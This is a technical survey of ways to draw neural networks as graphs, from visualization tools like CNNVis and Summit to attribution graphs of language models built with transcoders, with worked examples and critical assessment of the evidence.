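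Nie, Healey and colleagues, in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics*, combine two of these remedies in their tool TNNVis. A neural network's layers provide the rows, so they didn't need an algorithm to assign them. They decided against force-directed layouts, which treat edges as springs, because these can break up the layers. Users can set thresholds that hide weakly active neurons and weak edges, or they can replace the lines between two layers with a matrix that has one cell per connection. Cells never cross as lines do, and at one pixel per cell, a million connections fit in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The tool offers lines as well because a path is harder to follow through several matrices.

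### Graphs of operations

Engineers often avoid the problem by drawing operations instead of neurons. Each node stands for a step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the edges carry arrays of numbers. The graph of (x + y) × ln z, for instance, has one node each for the addition, the logarithm and the multiplication. The million connections between two layers of 1,000 neurons become a single matrix multiplication node, and the graph would look the same if each layer had ten neurons.

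Large models have thousands of operations. The graphs that Pan and colleagues simplified have 1,120 operations and 1,629 connections for the image classifier ResNet-50, and 5,698 operations and 7,340 connections for the language model BERT. The names that developers give to parts of a program define nested groups, so a tool can draw each group as one node until the user opens it.

Grouping operations can create loops that the computation doesn't have. If operation 1 feeds operation 2, which feeds operation 3, and operations 1 and 3 belong to the same group, the drawing has an arrow from the group to operation 2 and another back. Pan and colleagues remove such loops by splitting a group. This works for almost all loops among the top-level groups, but repeating it at every level could make the number of groups grow exponentially.

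They also hide many of the edges between large groups, leaving a small marker that shows the connections when the user points at it. Finally, they stack repeated structures, drawing each one once with the number of repetitions. BERT, for example, contains the same arrangement of operations many times. To find repetitions quickly, the program compares numerical codes computed from the types of nodes and edges in each part of the graph. At the third level of ResNet-50's groups, these methods reduced 710 nodes to 45 and 579 edges to 54.

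In a test of the tool, 24 people with deep learning experience used either the tool or TensorBoard, a widely used alternative, for four tasks such as estimating how many layers a network has. Users of the new tool were significantly more accurate on two tasks and significantly faster on one. However, the exact significance levels are doubtful because they come from a paired t-test, which is meant for repeated measurements of the same people, and each participant used only one tool.

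A graph of operations helps explain a network's design or locate a slow step. It doesn't show what the network has learned, because training changes the weights but usually not the operations. To show this, a graph must include neurons, or groups of them, and some measure of the connections between them.

### Small networks, neuron by neuron

In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) drew every neuron of small networks as a node. One kind of network classified points in a brain scan as belonging to a chosen tissue or not, using 11 inputs such as each point's brightness, position and neighbours. Users could select a point and see how the network classified it.

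Tzeng and Ma criticized earlier drawings whose line thickness showed only the weight, because a small weight in the next layer can leave a large one with little influence. Suppose input 1 has a weight of 4 to a hidden neuron whose weight to the output is 0.01, and input 2 has a weight of 1 to another hidden neuron whose weight to the output is 2. Input 1 has the thicker line, but the products of the weights are 0.04 and 2, so input 2 has 50 times the influence if the inputs are equal and the network is roughly linear. For a single selected point, Tzeng and Ma therefore multiply the two weights.

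For a set of points, they adapt a formula by Garson. With wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and vⱼ for the weight from j to the output, the share of input i in neuron j is

rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ vⱼ|

An input's importance is the sum of its shares over all hidden neurons, divided by the total for all inputs. In this version of the formula, vⱼ cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. A hidden neuron that hardly affects the output therefore counts as much as one that determines it, which is the mistake Tzeng and Ma wanted to avoid.

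They also recognized that an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence. To correct for this, they describe dividing each weight by the input's average value, but multiplying would make more sense. An input that averages 0.1 and has a weight of 10 contributes 1, the same as an input that averages 1 and has a weight of 1. Division would give them scores of 100 and 1.

Their best evidence comes from deleting the four hidden neurons that the drawing of one network showed as least important. This reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. Deleting four neurons that the drawing showed as important would have been a useful comparison, because a network with spare capacity might tolerate losing those too.

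### How CNNVis simplifies a network

CNNVis, a 2016 tool by Liu and colleagues, extends this kind of drawing to convolutional networks with many layers. It draws groups of neurons as nodes and bundles of connections as edges.

The program first groups the layers, starting a new group after each pooling layer. It initially shows one representative layer per group, and users can open a group to see all its layers. It also merges each convolutional layer with the ReLU that follows it, since their outputs correspond one to one.

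Within a layer, the program uses k-means or mean shift to cluster the neurons by their average activation on each class. On CIFAR-10, averaging replaces 50,000 activations per neuron with ten numbers. Users can drag a neuron to another cluster if they disagree with the result.

Each cluster appears as a large rectangle with two possible views:

- The image view shows, for each representative neuron, the image patch that activates it most. More important neurons get larger patches. An exact search for the tightest arrangement can take over an hour for only 25 patches, so the program divides them into small groups and arranges each group separately.
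- The matrix view shows the class averages as colours, with one row per neuron. The program orders the rows to make the sum of the cosine similarities between neighbouring rows as high as possible, so that similar neurons form visible blocks. The classes have the same order in every cluster, which lets users compare clusters.

CNNVis next combines the connections between two clusters. It averages the positive and negative weights separately and keeps both numbers, because a single average can hide strong connections. For example, if the only two connections are an excitatory one with a weight of +0.8 and an inhibitory one with a weight of −0.7, a single average would be 0.05, suggesting almost no connection. The separate averages are 0.8 and −0.7.

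Averaging the positive and negative weights separately hides how many weights went into each average. One weight of +0.8 and 99 weights of −0.1 give averages of 0.8 and −0.1, so the positive connection looks dominant. But the weights add up to −9.1, so the total effect is strongly negative if all the source neurons are equally active. Coloured areas in the drawing show the proportion of positive to negative connections, but a reader has to remember to check them.

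There may be too many edges even between clusters, so CNNVis bundles them into thicker strands. Liu and colleagues first tried bundling edges that are close together on the screen. The experts they worked with found this unhelpful because it combined strong and weak connections, so the researchers switched to biclustering, which groups the rows and columns of a table at the same time. Here, a bicluster is a set of input clusters and a set of output clusters, where the connections from every input to every output are similarly strong.

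The table below shows how this works for three input and three output clusters, with one strength per pair for simplicity.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 | 0.85 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Input 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

The program finds the largest absolute value, 0.9, and selects all connections of the same sign within a chosen tolerance of it. With a tolerance of 0.15, these are the four connections from inputs 1 and 2 to outputs 1 and 2, which form a bicluster. The program removes them, then finds −0.7 and selects −0.6 with it, which gives a bicluster of inputs 2 and 3 with output 3. It stops when the largest remaining absolute value is below a threshold such as 0.5, and hides the other connections unless the user asks for them.

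CNNVis draws each bicluster as a small node between the two layers, so ten inputs and ten outputs need 20 lines instead of 100. When lines are bundled by position, readers often can't tell which lines in a strand belong together. A bicluster avoids this problem because every input on one side connects to every output on the other. The drawback is that all the connections in it look equally strong.

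### What experts found with CNNVis

In the published case studies, experts used CNNVis on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The base network has ten convolutional layers in four groups, followed by two fully connected layers. One expert compared it with a version without the last group and one with twice as many convolutional layers.

| Convolutional layers | Test error | What the expert saw |
|---|---|---|
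| 7 | 11.94% | More clusters in the top layers that mix classes, such as cars and trucks |
| 10 | 11.33% | Clusters in the top layer that each respond to one class |
| 20 | 14.77% | Several successive layers with almost only positive weights |

The positive weights may explain why the extra layers were of little use. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, so a layer with positive weights computes mostly positive sums, which the next ReLU passes on unchanged. Such layers are nearly linear, so several of them do little more than one. This explains the redundancy but does not fully explain the higher error. Removing only those layers and retraining would have tested the explanation more directly.

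The evidence about the seven-layer network is weaker. Its error was only 0.61 percentage points higher than the base network's, a difference of 61 of the 10,000 test images, so another training run might have changed the result. An expert who already knows which network is worse may also be more likely to notice mixed clusters in it.

The same expert studied networks with the same number of layers but different widths.

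| Width relative to the base network | Test error | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The widest network clearly overfits, since its training loss is far below its test loss. In its lower layers, the expert found several neurons with the same top image patch and very similar rows in the matrix. He concluded that some neurons were redundant and that the drawing could help him decide which layers to narrow. The shared patches are better evidence of redundancy than the similar rows, because pictures of every class contain edges in many directions, and neurons that detect different edges may therefore have similar class averages. The paper doesn't report an experiment in which narrowing those layers reduced the error.

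In the narrowest network, one cluster in the last convolutional layer had three truck neurons and one car neuron, and the car neuron responded about equally to both classes. The expert saw this as a sign that the network was too small to distinguish similar classes, which fits its high error on the training images.

The most persuasive case is a training run that stopped improving. Another expert had replaced the base network's loss function, which measures how wrong its answers are, with the hinge loss. For two classes, this is max(0, 1 − t × o), where o is the network's score and t is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. According to the first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, he had also removed the function that turns scores into probabilities. The loss fell to about 2.0 and no further.

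He first coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing, and saw almost no change except in the top two layers. He then coloured them by weight, and saw that most were negative. Many neurons were silent on every class, and their share increased from lower to higher layers.

Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of −0.5 and −0.3. Its weighted input is −1.3, so the ReLU returns 0. Changing −0.5 to −0.49 still gives 0, so the training algorithm leaves the weight unchanged. If this happens on every image, the neuron keeps returning 0, and no error signal passes through it to the layers below.

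The expert then added batch normalization before each ReLU. This operation subtracts the average of a neuron's weighted inputs over a batch of images and divides the result by their standard deviation. For example, weighted inputs of −1, −2 and −3 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the neuron is active on at least one image and can learn again. The new network trained successfully and reached an error of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the base network.

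The repair targets the silent neurons and training recovered, which supports the diagnosis but isn't conclusive, since batch normalization often makes training easier for other reasons. The lower error also doesn't show that the hinge loss is better, because the paper gives no result for the base network with batch normalization and its original loss.

It is harder to judge how much of the credit belongs to the drawing. Liu and colleagues developed CNNVis over a year with six experts, three of whom are co-authors. The experts helped decide what the tool should show, and the one whose training run was stuck had supplied the base network. No comparison group worked on the same problem with ordinary tools. The expert said he had spent a long time printing out debugging information without success, which is a point in the tool's favour. However, a short table of the share of negative weights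 and silent neurons in each layer would have shown the same problem to someone who thought of making it. The case studies show that experts can make useful discoveries with CNNVis, but not that they make more discoveries, or make them faster, than they would without it.

The experts needed one or two hours to get used to the drawing, and two of them initially mistook a cluster for a single neuron. The matrix becomes hard to read with more than about 100 classes, and the layout can't handle recurrent networks unless someone unrolls them first.

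### Summit: one graph for a whole class

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) addressed the limit on the number of classes by drawing a separate graph for each class. Hohman, Park and colleagues applied it to InceptionV1 and all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each node is a channel, the set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image. Each graph covers nine main layers of the network.

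For every image, the program records each channel's highest activation. It divides this value by the sum for all channels in the layer to get the channel's share, then selects channels from the largest share down, stopping before their combined share exceeds 3%. If the top three channels have shares of 2%, 0.9% and 0.6%, it selects only the first two, because the third would bring the total to 3.5%. A channel's importance for a class is the number of images of that class for which the program selected it.

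The edges depend on how much one neuron influences another, which in a fully connected layer is the first neuron's activation multiplied by the weight between them. In a convolutional layer, the program convolves the first channel's activation map with the weights that link it to the second channel, and takes the highest value in the result as the influence. For each image, the program then selects the five channels in the previous layer that most influence each channel. The strength of an edge is the number of images for which the program selected it.

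The full graph still has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges. To shrink it, Hohman and colleagues use personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed to rank web pages. It scores each channel by how much time an imaginary walker would spend there. The walker mostly follows edges, preferring strong ones, and sometimes jumps to a channel that is important for the class. The program keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until they account for 7.5% of that layer's total score.

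The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, surprisingly had many detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers but none for fish. Detectors for fish bodies and scales appeared only in a middle layer, and there were none for a fish's eyes, face or fins. The researchers looked at the training images and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then checked the graph for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and it had no detectors for people.

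Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognize a tench. The graph makes this plausible but can't establish it, because a hand detector will be active on any photograph of a hand, whether or not its output affects the decision. The lionfish comparison has the same limitation. A better test would be to cover the hands in photographs of tench, or silence the hand channels, and see whether the network still recognizes the fish. Carter and colleagues ran a similar test on the same network by pasting a baseball into photographs of whales.

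Another of Summit's findings shows that the concern is realistic. Five channels were strongly active on images of every class without detecting anything meaningful. One of them responded to the frame of the image. Their high activation initially made them look like important features of many classes, so the researchers excluded them and recomputed all the graphs.

The method also leaves out inhibition, because it keeps the highest contributions and a channel that only lowers another channel's activation will rarely be among the top five. A network could distinguish black bears from brown bears partly by suppressing the answer "black bear" when it detects brown fur, and Summit would not show that connection. It does show separate channels for black and brown fur in the later layers, which suggests that the network relies on colour, but this too needs testing. The researchers presented Summit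 to machine learning professionals and planned long-term studies with them, but the paper contains no user study.

### When a large weight means a large effect

In networks with ReLUs, a weight's size is partly arbitrary, so a thick line in the drawing is not necessarily an important connection. Suppose a neuron without a bias has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 1 produces an activation of 2 and a contribution of 6 to the next layer. If the weights are 20 and 0.3 instead, the activation is 20, but the contribution is still 6. The network behaves identically, but the incoming line is now ten times thicker and the outgoing line ten times thinner.

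Multiplying the weight by the source neuron's activation solves this problem, since 2 × 3 equals 20 × 0.3. Nie and colleagues colour edges by this product, and Summit uses a version of it.

The sign of a connection into the output layer can be misleading. When this layer converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, only the differences between scores matter. Scores of −1 and −3 give the same probabilities as 1 and −1, about 88% and 12%. Adding a large enough amount to all of a neuron's weights into the output layer therefore turns negative edges positive without changing any prediction. In one such network, which assigns words to parts of speech, Nie and colleagues noticed that nearly all edges into the output layer were negative. The experts they worked with suggested that the network works by elimination, collecting evidence against each answer, but the negative signs alone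 are not evidence of this.

A connection's effect also depends on the receiving neuron and the next layer. On observation D, for example, silencing neuron 4 left neuron 5 unchanged despite the strong connection between them. Even when the receiving neuron responds, a small weight in the next layer can make its output irrelevant, as Tzeng and Ma originally objected.

| Tool | What determines the strength of an edge | Considers whether the source is active | Considers later weights | Shows inhibition |
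|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzeng and Ma, for one input | Product of two successive weights | In part | Yes | No |
| CNNVis | Average positive and negative weights | No | No | Yes |
| TNNVis | Weight times activation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summit | Number of images where the contribution is among the top five | Yes | No | Rarely |

A large weight is good evidence of a large effect only if the source neuron is active, the receiving neuron responds to the change, and later layers neither discard nor cancel the result. These conditions can hold for one input and fail for another, which is a problem for any graph that summarizes many inputs. If channel 1 influences channel 2 on half the images of a class, and channel 2 influences channel 3 only on the other half, Summit can draw a path from channel 1 to channel 3 that the network never used on any image. An attribution graph avoids this error because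 it covers a single prompt.

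## Attribution graphs of language models

An attribution graph shows the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Most of its nodes are sparse features, and the number on each arrow is the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues explain these graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small language model from Anthropic continued with "DAG", completing the acronym of the invented organisation. The model has 18 layers and was used only for research. The researchers also drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

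### Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder

Drawing arrows between the features of sparse autoencoders is hard. If one autoencoder describes the activations before an MLP and another describes those after it, no fixed weight links a feature in the first to a feature in the second, because the MLP is nonlinear. A transcoder solves this by replacing the MLP. It computes sparse features from the MLP's input and uses them to predict the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the input determines the feature's activation, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by that activation and adds to the output.

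Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but has separate decoder vectors for that layer and every later one. If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream at layer i, the activations of that layer's features and the predicted MLP output are

f⁽ⁱ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ⁱ⁾ x⁽ⁱ⁾)

m̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = Σₖ≤ᵢ D⁽ᵏ,ⁱ⁾ f⁽ᵏ⁾

E⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the encoder vectors of layer i, and D⁽ᵏ,ⁱ⁾ contains the decoder vectors from the features of layer k to layer i. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalizes both the squared prediction error in all layers and the activity of the features.

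The cross-layer design shortens the graph, because models often repeat the same feature in successive layers. This repetition may keep newer information, which is written at a larger scale, from overwhelming the old. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, Copenhagen features in layer 1 were enough.

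A shorter path is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

### Freezing what the transcoder can't explain

A language model with all its MLPs replaced is a poor copy of the original. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and it predicts the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5%. Errors in one layer carry over into the next. The researchers tested the copy only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of these tests.

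To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, and at every layer and token position they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze two nonlinear operations at the values from that run:

- The attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each attention head draws on earlier tokens.
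- The normalization denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides a vector to keep its size under control.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The researchers construct it to match, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder and the MLPs work in the same way. They use the local replacement model to make the effects of one feature on another linear, with only additions and multiplications by constants between the first feature's decoder and the second's encoder.

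Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for this prompt has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show the more interesting step, in which attention probably found the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. Ameisen and colleagues admit that missing steps like this make some of their graphs "essentially useless".

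The transcoder's errors can be just as big an obstacle. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words represented errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of nodes.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming arrows | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
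| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active transcoder feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed in one MLP output at one token position | No | Yes |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

Every arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one, as in the graph of any forward pass, so the graph is acyclic. Two features in the same layer can't affect each other, since both read the residual stream before either writes to it. A feature active on several tokens has a separate node for each token, and these nodes can't affect each other either, because they are in the same layer.

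The edge from a source node s to a target node t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight. No single connection in the model has this weight. It is the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes to layers 3 and 4, and the target reads from layer 5 at the same token. If the dot products of the two decoder vectors with the encoder vector are 0.3 and 0.1, the residual stream contributes 0.4. If a frozen attention head also gives this token a weight of 0.2, and its matrices turn the decoder vectors into one with a dot product of 0.5, that route adds 0.1. The virtual weight is then 0.5.

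The table below works out the edges for a target with three sources.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Feature 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 1.1, the target's pre-activation, which is the input to the JumpReLU. Feature 3 has the highest activation but less than half the effect of feature 1. If the target's threshold is 0.8, its activation is also 1.1. Without feature 1, the sum would be 0.1, and the target would be inactive. The edges thus account exactly for a feature's pre-activation, but the threshold makes its response to a change nonlinear.

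A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that finds gradients during training, computes all of a target's incoming edges. The compute needed to build the full graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### Pruning

Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, so even the acronym prompt has several hundred nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that short prompts can produce millions of edges. Their pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes.

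The program first replaces all edges with their absolute values and divides them by the total for each target, so that the shares of a target's input add up to 1. With A for the resulting matrix, which has one row per target and one column per source, the influence of each node on every other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A contains the direct effects, A² contains the effects along two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Because the graph is acyclic, no path has more steps than there are nodes, so the sum of these powers always ends. A node's score is its influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output token.

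In the example above, the shares of target t's input are 1.0/1.7, 0.3/1.7 and 0.4/1.7, or 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24. Suppose a single output token receives 75% of its input from t and 25% directly from feature 3.

| Node | Direct influence on the output | Influence through t | Total | Running share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | 43% |
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 68% |
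| Feature 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 92% |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 100% |

The program goes down this list and keeps nodes as long as the running share stays within a threshold. A threshold of 95% would drop only feature 2, while the default of 80% would also drop feature 3. This coarseness matters less in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The program then recalculates the shares for the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

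Taking absolute values counts inhibition as much as excitation, but it hides cancellation. If a feature's inputs are +10, −9 and +0.5, the first two account for 97% of the total and the third for 3%, even though the first two add up to only +1.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which promotes the output, and an error node supplies 10% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is then 0.9, and the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

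Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score, which gives cross-layer transcoders another advantage because their paths are shorter. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness was similar, at 0.80 and 0.78.

When the program removes a node, it counts the node's contribution as error, so the scores show how much error pruning adds. These are the figures for another acronym, that of the "International Advanced Security Group".

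| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths and leave a graph that a person can interpret.

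### Reading the graph on screen

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues built an interface that arranges the nodes horizontally by token and vertically by layer, with the prompt at the bottom and the possible outputs at the top. All arrows therefore point either straight up or up and to the right. An arrow that slants to the right shows information that attention carried to a later token.

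The Sugiyama algorithm can reorder the nodes in a row to reduce crossings, but this layout can't, because a node's position already shows its token and layer. It can only spread out nodes that share both. A force-directed layout would pull strongly connected nodes together, but nodes in an attribution graph are close because they belong to nearby tokens and layers, whether or not they affect each other. These fixed positions let a reader see at a glance where in the prompt and how deep in the model each step occurs.

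Since the layout can't untangle the edges, users follow them one node at a time. Clicking on a node lists the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most. For a feature, the interface also shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. To trace a path, users usually start at the output, click on one of its strongest inputs, and repeat this until they reach the prompt. In the acronym graph, this leads from "DAG" to features that promote "DAG", then to features for individual letters, and finally to the words those letters come from. Users can pin the important nodes to copy them to a separate, much smaller graph.

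### From features to supernodes

Three features are active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt. Each responds to the word in a different combination of letter case and context, but only its first letter, D, matters for this prompt. All three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw them as one box, which they call a supernode.

The finished diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any other letter. These features activate others for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the output. The "say D_" group contains six features and the "say _A" group only one. Each group also has a direct edge to the output that passes through attention but no further MLP. Other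 features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already begins with N, so that the model doesn't repeat the N.

"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

To calculate an edge between two supernodes, the program finds the share of each target member's input that comes from the source group. It then averages these shares, weighting each member by the fraction of its input that comes from outside the target group. Suppose the target group has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from the source group. The second gets half its input from the first member and 20% from the source group. The edge is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47, whereas a simple average would be 0.4.

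Supernodes are necessary partly because dictionaries divide concepts finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and every feature that promoted the word did so in only some contexts.

The researchers formed the groups by hand. Depending on the point they wanted to make, they grouped features active in similar contexts or features with similar effects. They tried clustering the features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. A supernode diagram is therefore an interpretation of the graph. It also leaves out nodes that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as features that recognize an arithmetic problem as arithmetic. They did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes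 explain.

### Summit's attribution graphs and global weights

Hohman and colleagues also use the term "attribution graphs" for the drawings made by their tool Summit. Each of those graphs summarizes all the training images of one class, and the strength of an edge is a count of images. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge is instead a signed effect on a single prompt, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation.

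A graph for one prompt doesn't show which connections the model uses in general. One could instead draw the virtual weights, leaving out the part that depends on attention, but interference makes these hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights by accident although they are never active together. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

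Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active the two are together:

V × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E is the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active on the same token, the result is zero, however large V is. This made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. But a feature that consistently prevents another from becoming active would also get a value of zero, so the formula can hide the strongest inhibition. Joining these averaged connections into a path raises the same problem as in Summit, since the model may never use all of them on the same prompt.

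### Software for drawing the graphs

At first, few people outside Anthropic could make these graphs, because the method requires a trained transcoder and special software. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that calculates a graph for any prompt, prunes it and displays it in the same interface. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library adds the most likely next tokens as output nodes until they account for 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

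The website Neuronpedia offers the same method without any programming for two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3 4B. It adds automatically written descriptions of the features and lets users save and share their graphs. The list of supported models has since grown. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion.

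Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce an earlier Anthropic finding on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph for Gemma-2-2B, one path runs from Dallas through a group of Texas features to "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the graph suggests that the model infers the state as an intermediate step. This example has become the standard test for newer methods. In another graph, for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, the basketball features and the Spanish-language features form separate paths.

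Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing resources because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open-source software for this step in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. The activations for the 300 million training tokens would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations. The software uses circuit-tracer to calculate the graphs and has its own interface, where users can group features and draw edges between the groups.

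Researchers have also extended circuit tracing to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and to diffusion models, which produce their output by removing noise over many steps. A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, so a graph that covers several steps needs a separate copy of each node for each step to stay acyclic, like an unrolled recurrent network.

### Graphs of neurons

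Graphs made from the model's own neurons have no error nodes and do not require training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues explained a model's choice of verb form with about 200 neurons. The usual objection to such graphs is that neurons have several meanings and that too many of them take part in any computation. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons counted the wrong units, the coordinates of the MLP's output, which, like those of the residual stream, are not neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

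The rest of the improvement came from RelP, a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. Like the local replacement model, RelP freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, but it also has to make the MLPs linear. In Llama's MLPs, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through the activation function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. When x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so the function becomes multiplication by 0.88.

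The product needs a different rule because the usual estimate of a factor's contribution, its value times the gradient, counts the output twice. Suppose a neuron's output is 3 × 4 = 12. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, so each gets a contribution of 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so each factor gets 6 and the contributions add up to 12. The whole calculation takes one backward pass, while the older method that Arora and colleagues compared it with took ten and gave less accurate circuits in almost all settings.

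They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. As in the transcoder graphs, small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as identifying the city's state.

Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transcoder features were much better than neurons, including in automated tests of interpretability. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and rated how easy the remaining ones were to understand. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on one task, fixed the others at their average values and measured whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. Neurons can therefore form a compact, accurate graph whose individual nodes are hard to name, which makes grouping them even more important.

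### Automatic supernodes

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to interpret one graph. Three projects from 2026 automate the grouping of features, each using different information about them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron by two lists of numbers for every prompt. One gives the contribution of each input token to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely output. For each list, the program computes the cosine similarity of two neurons and replaces negative values with zero. It then combines the two similarities, p and q, using the harmonic mean:

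2pq / (p + q)

For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.18, while the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as related only if both their causes and their effects are similar. If both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the result is zero. The program averages these values over prompts and then applies spectral clustering.

On questions about state capitals, almost none of the pairs within ADAG's 64 clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs within k-means clusters. The average silhouette score was 0.19, so the clusters are not sharply separated. Silencing the cluster that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" still lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

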